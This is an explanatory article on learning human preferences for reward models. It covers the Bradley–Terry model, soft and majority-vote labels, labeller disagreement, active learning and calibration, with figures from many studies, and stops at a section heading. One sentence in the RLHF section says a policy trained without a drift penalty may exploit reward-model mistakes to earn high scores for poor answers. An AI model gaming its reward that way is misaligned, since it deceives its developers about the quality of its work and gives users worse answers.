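# Soft labels, active learning and calibrated uncertainty in learning human preferences

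## Learning a model of preferences from comparisons

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that fits a model to people's judgements of which of two things is better. It is best known for its use in training chatbots and other AI systems. A developer shows a human labeller a prompt with two responses, and the labeller picks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is appealing because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write rules for one.

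Each step of learning preferences involves uncertainty. Labellers disagree with one another and with themselves, the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data, and labels cost money. Soft labels, active learning and calibration help with these problems. A soft label records a preference as a probability, such as 0.7, while a hard label records only which response won. Active learning lets the learner choose which comparisons people label next. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the outcomes it predicts with 70% probability occur. All three require a model that turns scores into probabilities, and nearly everyone uses the same model for this.

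### Why people compare instead of scoring

People use scores out of ten inconsistently, even though scoring seems simpler than comparing. One person's 7 is another person's 5, and the same person may mark more harshly at some times than at others. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both methods in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 participants in each. Some participants answered questions with numbers, and the others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into comparisons so that both groups' answers had the same form.

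Direct comparison had lower error and took less time in all seven experiments. For distances between cities, the error was 17% versus 46%, and the median time was 84 seconds versus 305. The difference in error was much smaller for advertising taglines, the task closest to judging a chatbot's prose, at 29% versus 31%. Taglines have no right answer, so "error" there means the rate at which participants contradicted each other.

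In a more recent experiment, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the judges the same as well. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, and each expert both rated paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. The experts' agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings.

However, each comparison carries at most one bit of information, and many comparisons together yield a ranking in arbitrary units. The paintings came in three categories, and comparisons within a category could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to bring back some of the ratings to set a common scale.

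### The Bradley–Terry model and log loss

The standard way from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. According to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. It has long served to rank sports teams and players. Applied to a chatbot, it takes the reward gap, which is the first response's score minus the second's, and converts it into a preference probability p, the probability that a labeller prefers the first response:

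p = sigmoid(reward gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−reward gap))

A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.85 about 70%, and a gap of 2.2 about 90%. Negative gaps mirror these, so −0.85 gives about 30%. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 3 can be interpreted only relative to another score.

The developer fits the scores by minimising the log loss, which is the average, over all labelled comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed label. A confident prediction adds little to this loss when it is right and a lot when it is wrong.

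| Reward gap | p | Loss if the first response wins | Loss if the second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 1.21 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.31 |

Suppose ten people label the same comparison and seven choose the first response. A model that predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Predicting 70% lowers the loss to 0.61, the minimum, and predicting 90% raises it to 0.76. So log loss favours values of p close to the true frequency and penalizes overconfidence. With only one hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model scores the chosen response further above the other, and only the other comparisons in the data or a deliberate constraint on the model limit that gap.

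Each comparison in a training set normally has one label, and each response typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with public chatbot rankings, where 130 chatbots had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each chatbot. One comparison per response is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model computes the score from the text. Developers usually build the reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. Similar responses then get similar scores, and the model predicts the result of a new comparison by generalising from others.

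### From scores to a trained policy

In RLHF, the chatbot being trained is called the policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without this penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's mistakes and get high scores for poor answers.

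*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train a policy without a separate reward model. The policy that best balances reward against drift from the starting model has an exact formula, which can be rearranged to give the reward of a response as β × log(its probability under the policy / its probability under the starting model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here β sets how heavily drift is penalized. The prompt term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, therefore puts the policy's log ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on the comparisons with the same log loss. A DPO-trained policy still implies a reward gap and a p for every comparison.

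### Two comparisons at 50%

A p of 0.5 can mean very different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. One answer explains the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and the other covers something else instead. Suppose that half the labellers come from families poor enough to qualify, and that each labeller prefers the answer that is more useful to them. A reward model trained on thousands of these labels correctly predicts 50%, and a thousand more labels would not change the prediction.

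Suppose instead that the two answers are about repairing a church organ, and the training set contains nothing like them. The model has no basis for telling the answers apart, so it gives them equal scores and p is again 0.5. But nineteen out of twenty organ builders might pick the first answer. In this case, a few labels would change the prediction a great deal.

The Pell Grant comparison has high aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the labels themselves that remains however much training data there is. The organ comparison has high epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. The value of p doesn't distinguish the two, so a learner that requested labels wherever p was near 50% would request as many for the Pell Grant comparison as for the organ comparison. High epistemic uncertainty also doesn't always produce a p near 50%. A network may score the longer of two unfamiliar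 answers 2.2 higher because longer answers were preferred in its training data, and so predict a 90% chance that the longer one is preferred without good evidence.

How much of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the model receives as input. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. If the model also received each labeller's family income, it could predict most of the Pell Grant split.

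Even the same person's choices vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of them. This rate was 74% where they had first judged the response "much better" and 59% where they had judged it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected from random choice. The sample is small, so these figures give only a rough idea of the size of the effect. A person who chose one response with a probability of 80% each time, independently, would make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a hard label would treat whichever response they chose as certain to be preferred.

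### One scale for everyone

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one scale of quality fits everyone. Sun and colleagues describe the assumptions it needs when the data are human labels. Each response has a fixed true value, but each labeller sees that value shifted by a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. The difference between the labeller's biases for the two responses follows the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution in every comparison. Under these assumptions, all disagreement between labellers is noise around the true values.

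Critics object that much disagreement between labellers reflects conflicting values. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that the standard method treats labellers as interchangeable and these conflicts as measurement error. When people want different things, fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election without stating the voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues identified the implicit rule. They proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs and no constraint on the score each response can receive, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives.

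In an invented example, 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The majority prefers A to both B and C. But B beats C with everyone and A with 40%, so its average win rate is 70%, while A's is 60%. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks B first and predicts that A beats B about 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. More labels of the same kind will not fix this, because no single set of scores can reproduce these win rates. Halpern and colleagues note that ranking responses this way favours those that nobody much minds over those that some people love and others reject. That may be a reasonable compromise, but the developer has not knowingly chosen it. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of the college example, most customers are well off, and the chatbot learns to say less about the Pell Grant to the students who need it.

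*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that minimising log loss recovers the true probabilities if one scale describes the preferences. Otherwise, it finds the nearest set of probabilities that one scale can produce, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the example above, a dataset containing only comparisons of A with B would give A its correct 60%. In active learning, the choice of which comparisons to label therefore also changes which approximation the model learns when people's preferences do not fit one scale.

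If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores assigned to the three can reproduce those preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a theorem that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of labellers grows, at least when their preferences are unrestricted. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two responses, however many are collected, cannot identify the different types of labeller behind a split, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more.

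The model has survived these objections because it is simple and because it works well where labellers largely agree, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. It can also be repaired, for example by giving each labeller a reliability factor or fitting separate scores for different groups. Sun and colleagues argue in its defence that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order to pick the best one, and that other methods can do this too. That argument is reasonable for picking the best response, but it helps less when p itself is needed, as it is for soft labels and calibration.

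### An early system with all the parts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a system that already had most of the components for handling uncertainty. They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Labellers watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. A reward model learned from their answers while the policy trained on the reward model's scores. As the policy improved, labellers compared new clips of its behaviour.

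The labellers could also call two clips equally good. The system stored such a tie as half a win for each clip, in effect a soft label of 0.5. Training on this label moves the two clips' scores closer together. If a labeller could not compare the clips, the system dropped the comparison.

The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then becomes 0.9p + 0.05, which turns 90% into 86% and always stays between 5% and 95%. This limits the loss on any one label to about 3.0. Without that limit, a single mistake on an obvious comparison could produce an enormous loss and distort the model's scores.

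They trained an ensemble of three reward models instead of one, each on a different random sample of the labelled comparisons, and averaged their normalised scores. To choose queries, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict which clip people would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This is meant to target epistemic uncertainty. If all three models predict 50% for a pair, they agree, so the system does not send people that pair.

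For each model, the researchers held out 1/e of the comparisons (about 37%) from training and used them to set the regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. They strengthened the penalty when the loss on the held-out comparisons rose above 1.5 times the training loss, and weakened it when that loss fell below 1.1 times the training loss.

The system needed few labels for its time. With 700 human labels per task, it performed nearly as well on the eight simulated robotics tasks as a policy trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 labels each. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels, another robot learned to run on one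 leg from 800, and a car in a driving game learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300.

They then removed the parts one at a time. These tests used a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and they averaged results over five runs for robotics and three for Atari. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training clearly made results worse. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Choosing queries at random instead of by disagreement gave mixed results, and on some tasks the random queries did better. Christiano and colleagues called their method "a crude approximation" to asking for the most valuable label. Because the simulated labeller was always correct and consistent, these tests did not show how well selection by disagreement works with noisy human labels.

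## Where probabilistic labels come from

A hard label looks the same whether the labeller would make that choice every time or only four times in five. A probabilistic label records the difference. Developers can get one by counting the votes of several labellers, asking labellers to grade how much better the chosen option is, asking them to state a probability, or using an AI judge.

### Counting votes

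The simplest soft label is a vote share. If five people compare two responses and four prefer the first, q is 0.8. But five votes are weak evidence about everyone else. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of people who prefer the first response runs from about 0.28 to 0.99. The lower end is 0.28 because, if only 28% of people preferred the first response, five randomly chosen labellers would still give it at least four votes 2.5% of the time. With 40 votes out of 50, the share is still 0.8, but the interval narrows to about 0.66 to 0.90.

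Small panels also produce too many extreme labels. Three votes out of three give a q of 1, which is a hard label again. A common correction starts from a uniform prior, the assumption that every share between 0 and 1 was equally likely before anyone voted. In practice this means adding one imaginary vote for each side, so that k votes out of n give:

q = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With this correction, four votes out of five give 5/7, or about 0.71, and three out of three give 0.8. Forty out of fifty give about 0.79, because two imaginary votes have little effect among fifty real ones. The drawback is that the correction also pulls q towards 0.5 on comparisons where everyone really agrees.

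A vote share also depends on who votes. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In 2,885 of these, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but in 9.2% of those cases the two groups chose opposite winners. Pooling the four votes would give such a comparison a q of 0.5, even though the labellers within each group agreed.

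Human votes are slow to collect. The professional labellers in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, each judged about 40 sets of three responses in an eight-hour day, or one set every 12 minutes. At that speed, five people's judgements of a single set take an hour of work in total.

### Graded answers

Another approach is to get more information from each labeller. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people grade each comparison. The six grades ran from "much better" to "slightly better" for one response, then from "slightly better" to "much better" for the other.

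*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) converts the grades to numbers from 0 to 1, with a tie at 0.5, and assumes that the average grade equals the share of people who prefer the first response. Under this assumption, which the paper calls the "wisdom of the crowd", one labeller's grade can be too high or too low, as long as such errors cancel out over many labellers.

Differences in how labellers use a rating scale may not cancel out, because habits differ between whole groups. Two companies supplied the labellers for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and one company's labellers mostly chose the middle grade, "better", while the other's stayed closer to "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though the second group may also have had easier prompts. Individuals differ too. Among the 15 experts who rated paintings for Zhao and colleagues, the average rating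 ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of ratings at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%.

Repeated judgements can be used to estimate soft labels. To predict the same person's next answer, the labels can be set to the repeat rates from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which are 0.59 for "slightly better" and 0.74 for "much better". These rates are rough. The first comes from 29 comparisons, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8, and switching to "about the same" counted as not repeating the preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built its own reward model from only the 291 clearest preferences. This made the labels more consistent but removed the comparisons where a soft label differs most from a hard one.

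### Asking for a probability

Votes can hide doubt that all the labellers share. If everyone is 51% sure that a blurry photo shows a truck and 49% sure that it shows a car, everyone answers "truck" and the vote share is 100%, however many people vote. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives a similar example as a reason to ask people for probabilities directly.

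The researchers recruited 248 people to label 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories. They mostly chose images on which earlier labellers had disagreed. Each person named the most likely category and gave its probability, with the option of doing the same for a second category. People also ticked any categories that were definitely wrong. The instructions asked them to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might answer, so the probabilities may reflect both a person's own uncertainty and their guess about other people's answers.

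Collins and colleagues needed only about six people per image to produce labels similar to the vote shares of about 51 people in an earlier study, and image classifiers trained on either set performed about equally well. But each answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a plain vote, so six people spent 192 seconds in total on an image, while 51 voters spent 92. They concluded that their method needs far fewer people but has no clear advantage in total time.

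The extra time should matter less for chatbot responses. A labeller choosing between two responses only has to add one number, and reading the responses can already take minutes. A harder problem is that people are often biased when they judge probabilities, and one person's "50%" may not mean the same as another's. The experiment covered only images with a fixed list of categories, so it is weak evidence about how well people can quantify their preference between two essays.

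### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that compares responses in place of a person. A developer can ask it for a probability, read off the probability it assigns to each possible answer, or put a reward model's scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead counts several reward models as voters in one of its four datasets and uses their vote share. All of these methods take very little compute. In Jha's tests, judging 2,500 comparisons in both orders took 49 to 122 minutes on a single workstation, or roughly one second per judgement.

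Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three current language models for probabilities on texts that people had already labelled for opinion or hate speech. For every model and both datasets, the probabilities were closer to the human vote shares than the models' single best answers (hard labels) were. This is a weak test, since almost any hedging brings a label closer to a split vote. When the models' labels replaced human labels in a statistical analysis, the probabilities gave smaller errors than the hard labels in only five of nine cases. After Wang and Li corrected both with a small sample of human labels, the probabilities did better in all nine.

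AI judges also have their own distortions. The three that Jha tested reversed their preference in 24% to 45% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places. When Jha changed only one judge's required answer format, it gave the same answer just 47% of the time. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

Judging every comparison in both orders and averaging the results reduces the first problem. Adding judges helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), human labellers agreed with one another on nearly 80% of pairs, and AI judges on more than 90%, so the vote shares from a panel of AI judges will tend to be too close to 0 or 1. High agreement among judges also doesn't show that they match the people they stand in for. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to users' stored memories predicted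 only 59.6% of those users' clear preferences.

### More labellers or more comparisons

A budget of 10,000 votes can cover 10,000 comparisons once or 1,000 comparisons ten times. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured how quickly extra labellers stop helping. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on the vote shares of small random groups of these people and compared them with models trained on majority votes and models trained on all 100 votes.

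The answer depended on the measure. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human vote shares. Entropy correlation is higher when the model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. For each smaller group of labellers, the table gives the fraction of the improvement achieved with all 100.

| Labellers per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
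|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Identifying divisive items also requires good estimates of the less popular answers, which imaginary votes can't provide. With ten labellers, adding an imaginary third of a vote to each answer brought the improvement in KL divergence to 99% of what all 100 labellers achieved, but made no significant difference to the entropy correlation. Kohli found the same pattern in a dataset of safety judgements, where three labellers achieved 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

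These experiments kept the set of items fixed, so they do not show whether it would have been better to collect votes on new items instead. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tests this with simulated budgets. Spreading votes evenly over many items beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budgets, significantly at 14. Extra votes on the same item also quickly became less useful. In three datasets of emotion labels, the first additional vote reduced log loss by 0.58, 0.58 and 0.18, and the next by 0.22, 0.18 and 0.07. According to the paper, this is not a rule for every project.

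The same is likely to hold in reward modelling, because a reward model generalises between similar comparisons. It can learn that 70% of people prefer concise answers by training on 100 different comparisons with one vote each, and these cover more topics than 100 votes on a single comparison would. However, a developer with only one vote per comparison can't check whether the model correctly predicts which comparisons divide people. A sensible compromise is to collect one vote on most comparisons and many votes on a small subset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which has such a subset of 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people.

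Graded answers can reduce the number of people who need to be asked. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, then used the answers of a few to predict how the others' answers were distributed. On a five-point scale, a trained model predicted as well as simple averaging with a prior while using about 44% fewer people. With yes-or-no answers it had almost no advantage, because averaging already captures most of the information in a binary vote.

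### What a 70% vote can mean

Even a perfectly measured vote share can have several explanations. Suppose that exactly 70% of a very large group prefers the first response. Everyone may be nearly indifferent and choose the first response 70% of the time, or 70% of people may always choose it and the other 30% never. It could also be that 40% firmly prefer it and the remaining 60% have no preference but guess because they have to choose.

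*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, however many people vote. Asking the same people again, or letting them abstain, can tell the cases apart.

| Who the labellers are | Votes for the first response | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
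| Everyone chooses the first 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always choose the first, 30% always the second | 70% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always choose the first, 60% guess | 70% | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Saravanan and colleagues derive a measure of lasting disagreement, τ, from the difference between the two disagreement rates:

τ = 2 × (rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person changes answer)

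Here τ is the variance between people's average answers when a vote for the first response counts as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. It is 0 for the nearly indifferent group, 0.84 for the firmly divided one and 0.24 for the group with many guessers. If everyone is nearly indifferent, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise. A firm split is a reason to give different people different responses, and a high rate of abstention is a reason to ask a better question.

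The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their underlying preference. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more decided than they are, so the second question should come days later. Measuring τ for a single comparison also takes many votes. The paper's simulations used 512 anonymous votes per comparison in addition to the repeats. It is more realistic to estimate the average level of lasting disagreement in a dataset by repeating a few hundred different comparisons.

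Repeats show how much lasting disagreement there is, but not who prefers what. To learn that, a developer needs to know which labels came from the same person. The typical labeller completed 26 conversations in Community Alignment and 6 in PRISM, an earlier dataset, so it is easier to notice in Community Alignment that somebody consistently prefers short answers. Developers can't find such patterns in datasets that discard labellers' identities.

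Vote shares also don't measure how strongly people feel. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a population in which 70% very slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. Standard reward learning still picks the majority's option, even when the minority loses far more than the majority gains. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), no method can recover a population's average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. Grades give some information about how strongly people feel. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues, 60% of people approve of an abortion policy and 60% approve of a traffic policy, but on a finer scale the answers about abortion cluster at the extremes.

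### Estimating labellers' reliability

Crowd models assume that every comparison has one right answer and that votes split because some labellers find it more often than others. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It starts with the majority's answers and estimates how often each labeller gives them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable labellers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

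In the simplest version, a labeller who is right with probability a multiplies the odds of their chosen answer by a / (1 − a). Suppose two labellers who are right 60% of the time choose the first response, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses the second. The odds that the first response is better are 1.5 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.25, a probability of 20%, although it received 67% of the votes.

Modelling labellers' reliability is useful when a right answer exists and carelessness is the main problem, as when labellers judge which of two responses gets a calculation right. It is misleading for questions of taste. If 100 labellers who are each right 70% of the time split 70 to 30 for the first response, the odds that it is the right answer are (7/3)^40. The model therefore gives it a probability of almost 1, although only 70% of the labellers preferred it. Kohli warns that such models collapse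 the information in a split vote and recommends using raw counts to preserve it. The models also estimate reliability from agreement with other people, so a careful labeller with unusual tastes gets a low estimate.

### Error or information

How much labellers agree depends heavily on how a project measures agreement and which labels it keeps. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed all the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those for comparisons that the published HelpSteer2 left out because labellers disagreed. They found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, not counting cases where every preference was slight. They also calculated a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large differences more than small ones.

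| Dataset | Labels included | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All | Kappa 0.27 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | All | Kappa 0.39 | Zhang and colleagues |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | After filtering | Kappa 0.89 | Wang and colleagues |
| TaP | Sample of 300 | Nearly 80% of pairs | *TaP* |

Filtering partly explains why the 0.89 looks far better than the rest. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest grades for each comparison, and dropped the comparison if those three were still more than two points apart. Someone who builds soft labels from the filtered data will therefore underestimate how much people disagree.

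Researchers who filter out disagreement regard much of it as error, and some of it clearly is. After pilot rounds for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that handle both images and text, the researchers rewrote the instructions, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), reviews by additional people raised the kappa for helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706. The labellers in *Cheems* had to follow written guidelines instead of their personal judgement and discuss disagreements until they reached a consensus. This makes the labels more consistent, but they then reflect the guidelines more than the labellers' own preferences.

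Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct training target rather than a noisy estimate of one true label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

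In practice, most comparisons of chatbot responses involve some of both. Zhang and colleagues studied a sample of disagreements between labellers and found that factors such as style, length or an ambiguous prompt influenced more than 75% of them. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which labellers may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences.

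They give good evidence that labellers had sensible grounds for disagreeing, but weaker evidence that the disagreements would last. A person may prefer the short answer today and the long one next week, with a sensible reason each time. No labeller in these datasets judged the same comparison twice, so the data can't show how often this happens.

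## Training on probabilistic labels

A developer who has a soft label q for a comparison can put it straight into the log loss. The loss then includes both possible answers, each weighted by its probability:

loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

Statisticians call this formula cross-entropy. When q is 1 or 0, only one term remains, and the formula becomes the usual log loss for a hard label. When q is 0.7, it equals the average log loss over ten labellers, seven of whom chose the first response.

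### Where training stops

Training adjusts the scores in small steps to lower the loss. Each step depends on the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the reward gap widens. A wider gap raises log(p) at a rate of 1 − p and lowers log(1 − p) at a rate of p, so:

gradient = −q × (1 − p) + (1 − q) × p = p − q

Training widens the gap when p is below q, because the gradient is negative, and narrows it when p is above q. The loss is lowest when p equals q, which happens at a gap of 0.85 if q is 0.7.

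Suppose a model predicts 90% for this comparison. With the soft label, the gradient is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so training brings the two scores closer together. With a hard label for the first response, the gradient is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training pushes the scores further apart. The same happens at 99% or 99.9%, because the prediction never reaches 1. If a comparison only has a hard label, training therefore pushes the gap between the scores towards infinity. If early stopping or a penalty on large scores limits the gap, its size depends more on those settings than on how many people agree.

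### Single votes and majority votes

A large set of hard labels can still teach a model the right probabilities. Let p be the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first of two responses. If 70% of people prefer the first response and the developer asks one of them at random, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p − 1 with probability 0.7 and p with probability 0.3. On average it is p − 0.7, the same as with a soft label of 0.7. Single votes only add noise, with a variance of q(1 − q), where q is the share of people who prefer the first response. The variance is 0.21 here, and using the share of n votes as the label divides it by n.

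This averaging requires the model to treat similar comparisons alike. A network large enough to memorise each comparison can instead learn a separate gap for each one and push that gap towards whichever response its single vote favoured.

Majority voting distorts the average label. If five labellers each prefer the first response with probability 0.7, it gets three, four or five votes with probabilities of 0.31, 0.36 and 0.17 respectively, so it wins the majority about 84% of the time. A reward model trained on many such labels learns a preference rate of about 84% instead of the true 70%.

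| Voters per comparison | How often the majority picks the favourite | Reward gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 25 | 98% | 4.0 |

A developer who pays for more votes but keeps only the majority label therefore gets a more overconfident model. That may be what the developer wants when looking for the one right answer to a factual question, but for predicting how people will choose, one randomly chosen vote is a better label than the majority of 25.

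Adding an imaginary vote for each side has the opposite effect. With five votes and a true rate of 0.7, raw vote shares average 0.70, while corrected shares average 4.5/7, or about 0.64. A reward model that pools many comparisons will learn this bias. A small correction can still be worthwhile. In Kohli's experiment, a correction of a third of a vote improved the fit.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that single votes and soft labels give the same average gradient for any number of categories. To test whether the extra noise from single votes matters, they trained image classifiers using the 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that have vote shares from about 51 people each, holding out a fifth for testing. One version used the vote shares as soft labels. Another drew a new hard label at random from those shares before each pass through the data. The table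 gives averages over ten runs.

| Training labels | Log loss against human vote shares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% |
| Random vote, redrawn every pass | 0.505 | 87.0% |
| Majority vote with label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% |

The soft labels and the redrawn votes performed equally well, within the variation between runs, and far better than majority votes. But the votes had to be redrawn often. Keeping each random label for 5 passes before redrawing it raised the log loss from 0.503 to 0.546, and keeping it for 50 passes raised it to 0.669. This is consistent with the network memorising labels that stayed the same for too long. The single votes in most preference datasets never change, so repeated passes through them carry the same risk.

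Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also simulated having only 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image. Hard votes did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. With ten votes, for example, hard votes scored 0.549 and soft labels 0.579, where lower is better. The noise from single votes may keep a network from fitting an inaccurate vote share too closely. This evidence is weak because each result averages only five runs, none of the 12 differences is significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the soft-label result was worse with 50 votes than with 25. The experiment also used only one dataset and one network design.

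### What soft labels improve

Singh and colleagues compared training on soft labels with training on majority votes, using three datasets that covered pairs of sentences, the politeness of requests, and photographs that people find hard to classify. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the human vote shares by 13%, 16% and 32% respectively. (The paper gives the average as 32%, but these figures average about 20%.) Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two. Soft labels have a built-in advantage on KL divergence, because training on them minimises it. The models' uncertainty also matched human disagreement better on all three datasets, which is more informative.

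In comparisons like this, a model trained on soft labels may improve simply because collecting several new votes per item also corrects mistakes in the original labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from that of the soft labels themselves. They had 480 people relabel images of handwritten digits, with about six people per image, and trained networks on the original labels, the new majority votes, and soft labels made from the same votes. For each image, the majority vote matches the most popular answer in the soft label, so corrected mistakes cannot explain a difference between networks trained on the two.

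The new majority disagreed with the original label on about 3% of the standard images. Just scoring the same models against the new labels raised their measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Soft labels also helped. On images that people disagreed about, training on soft labels instead of majority votes raised the accuracy of the best of the three network designs from 69.8% to 73.7%, scored against the original labels. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the larger benefits are better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results between training runs.

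### Label smoothing as a cheap control

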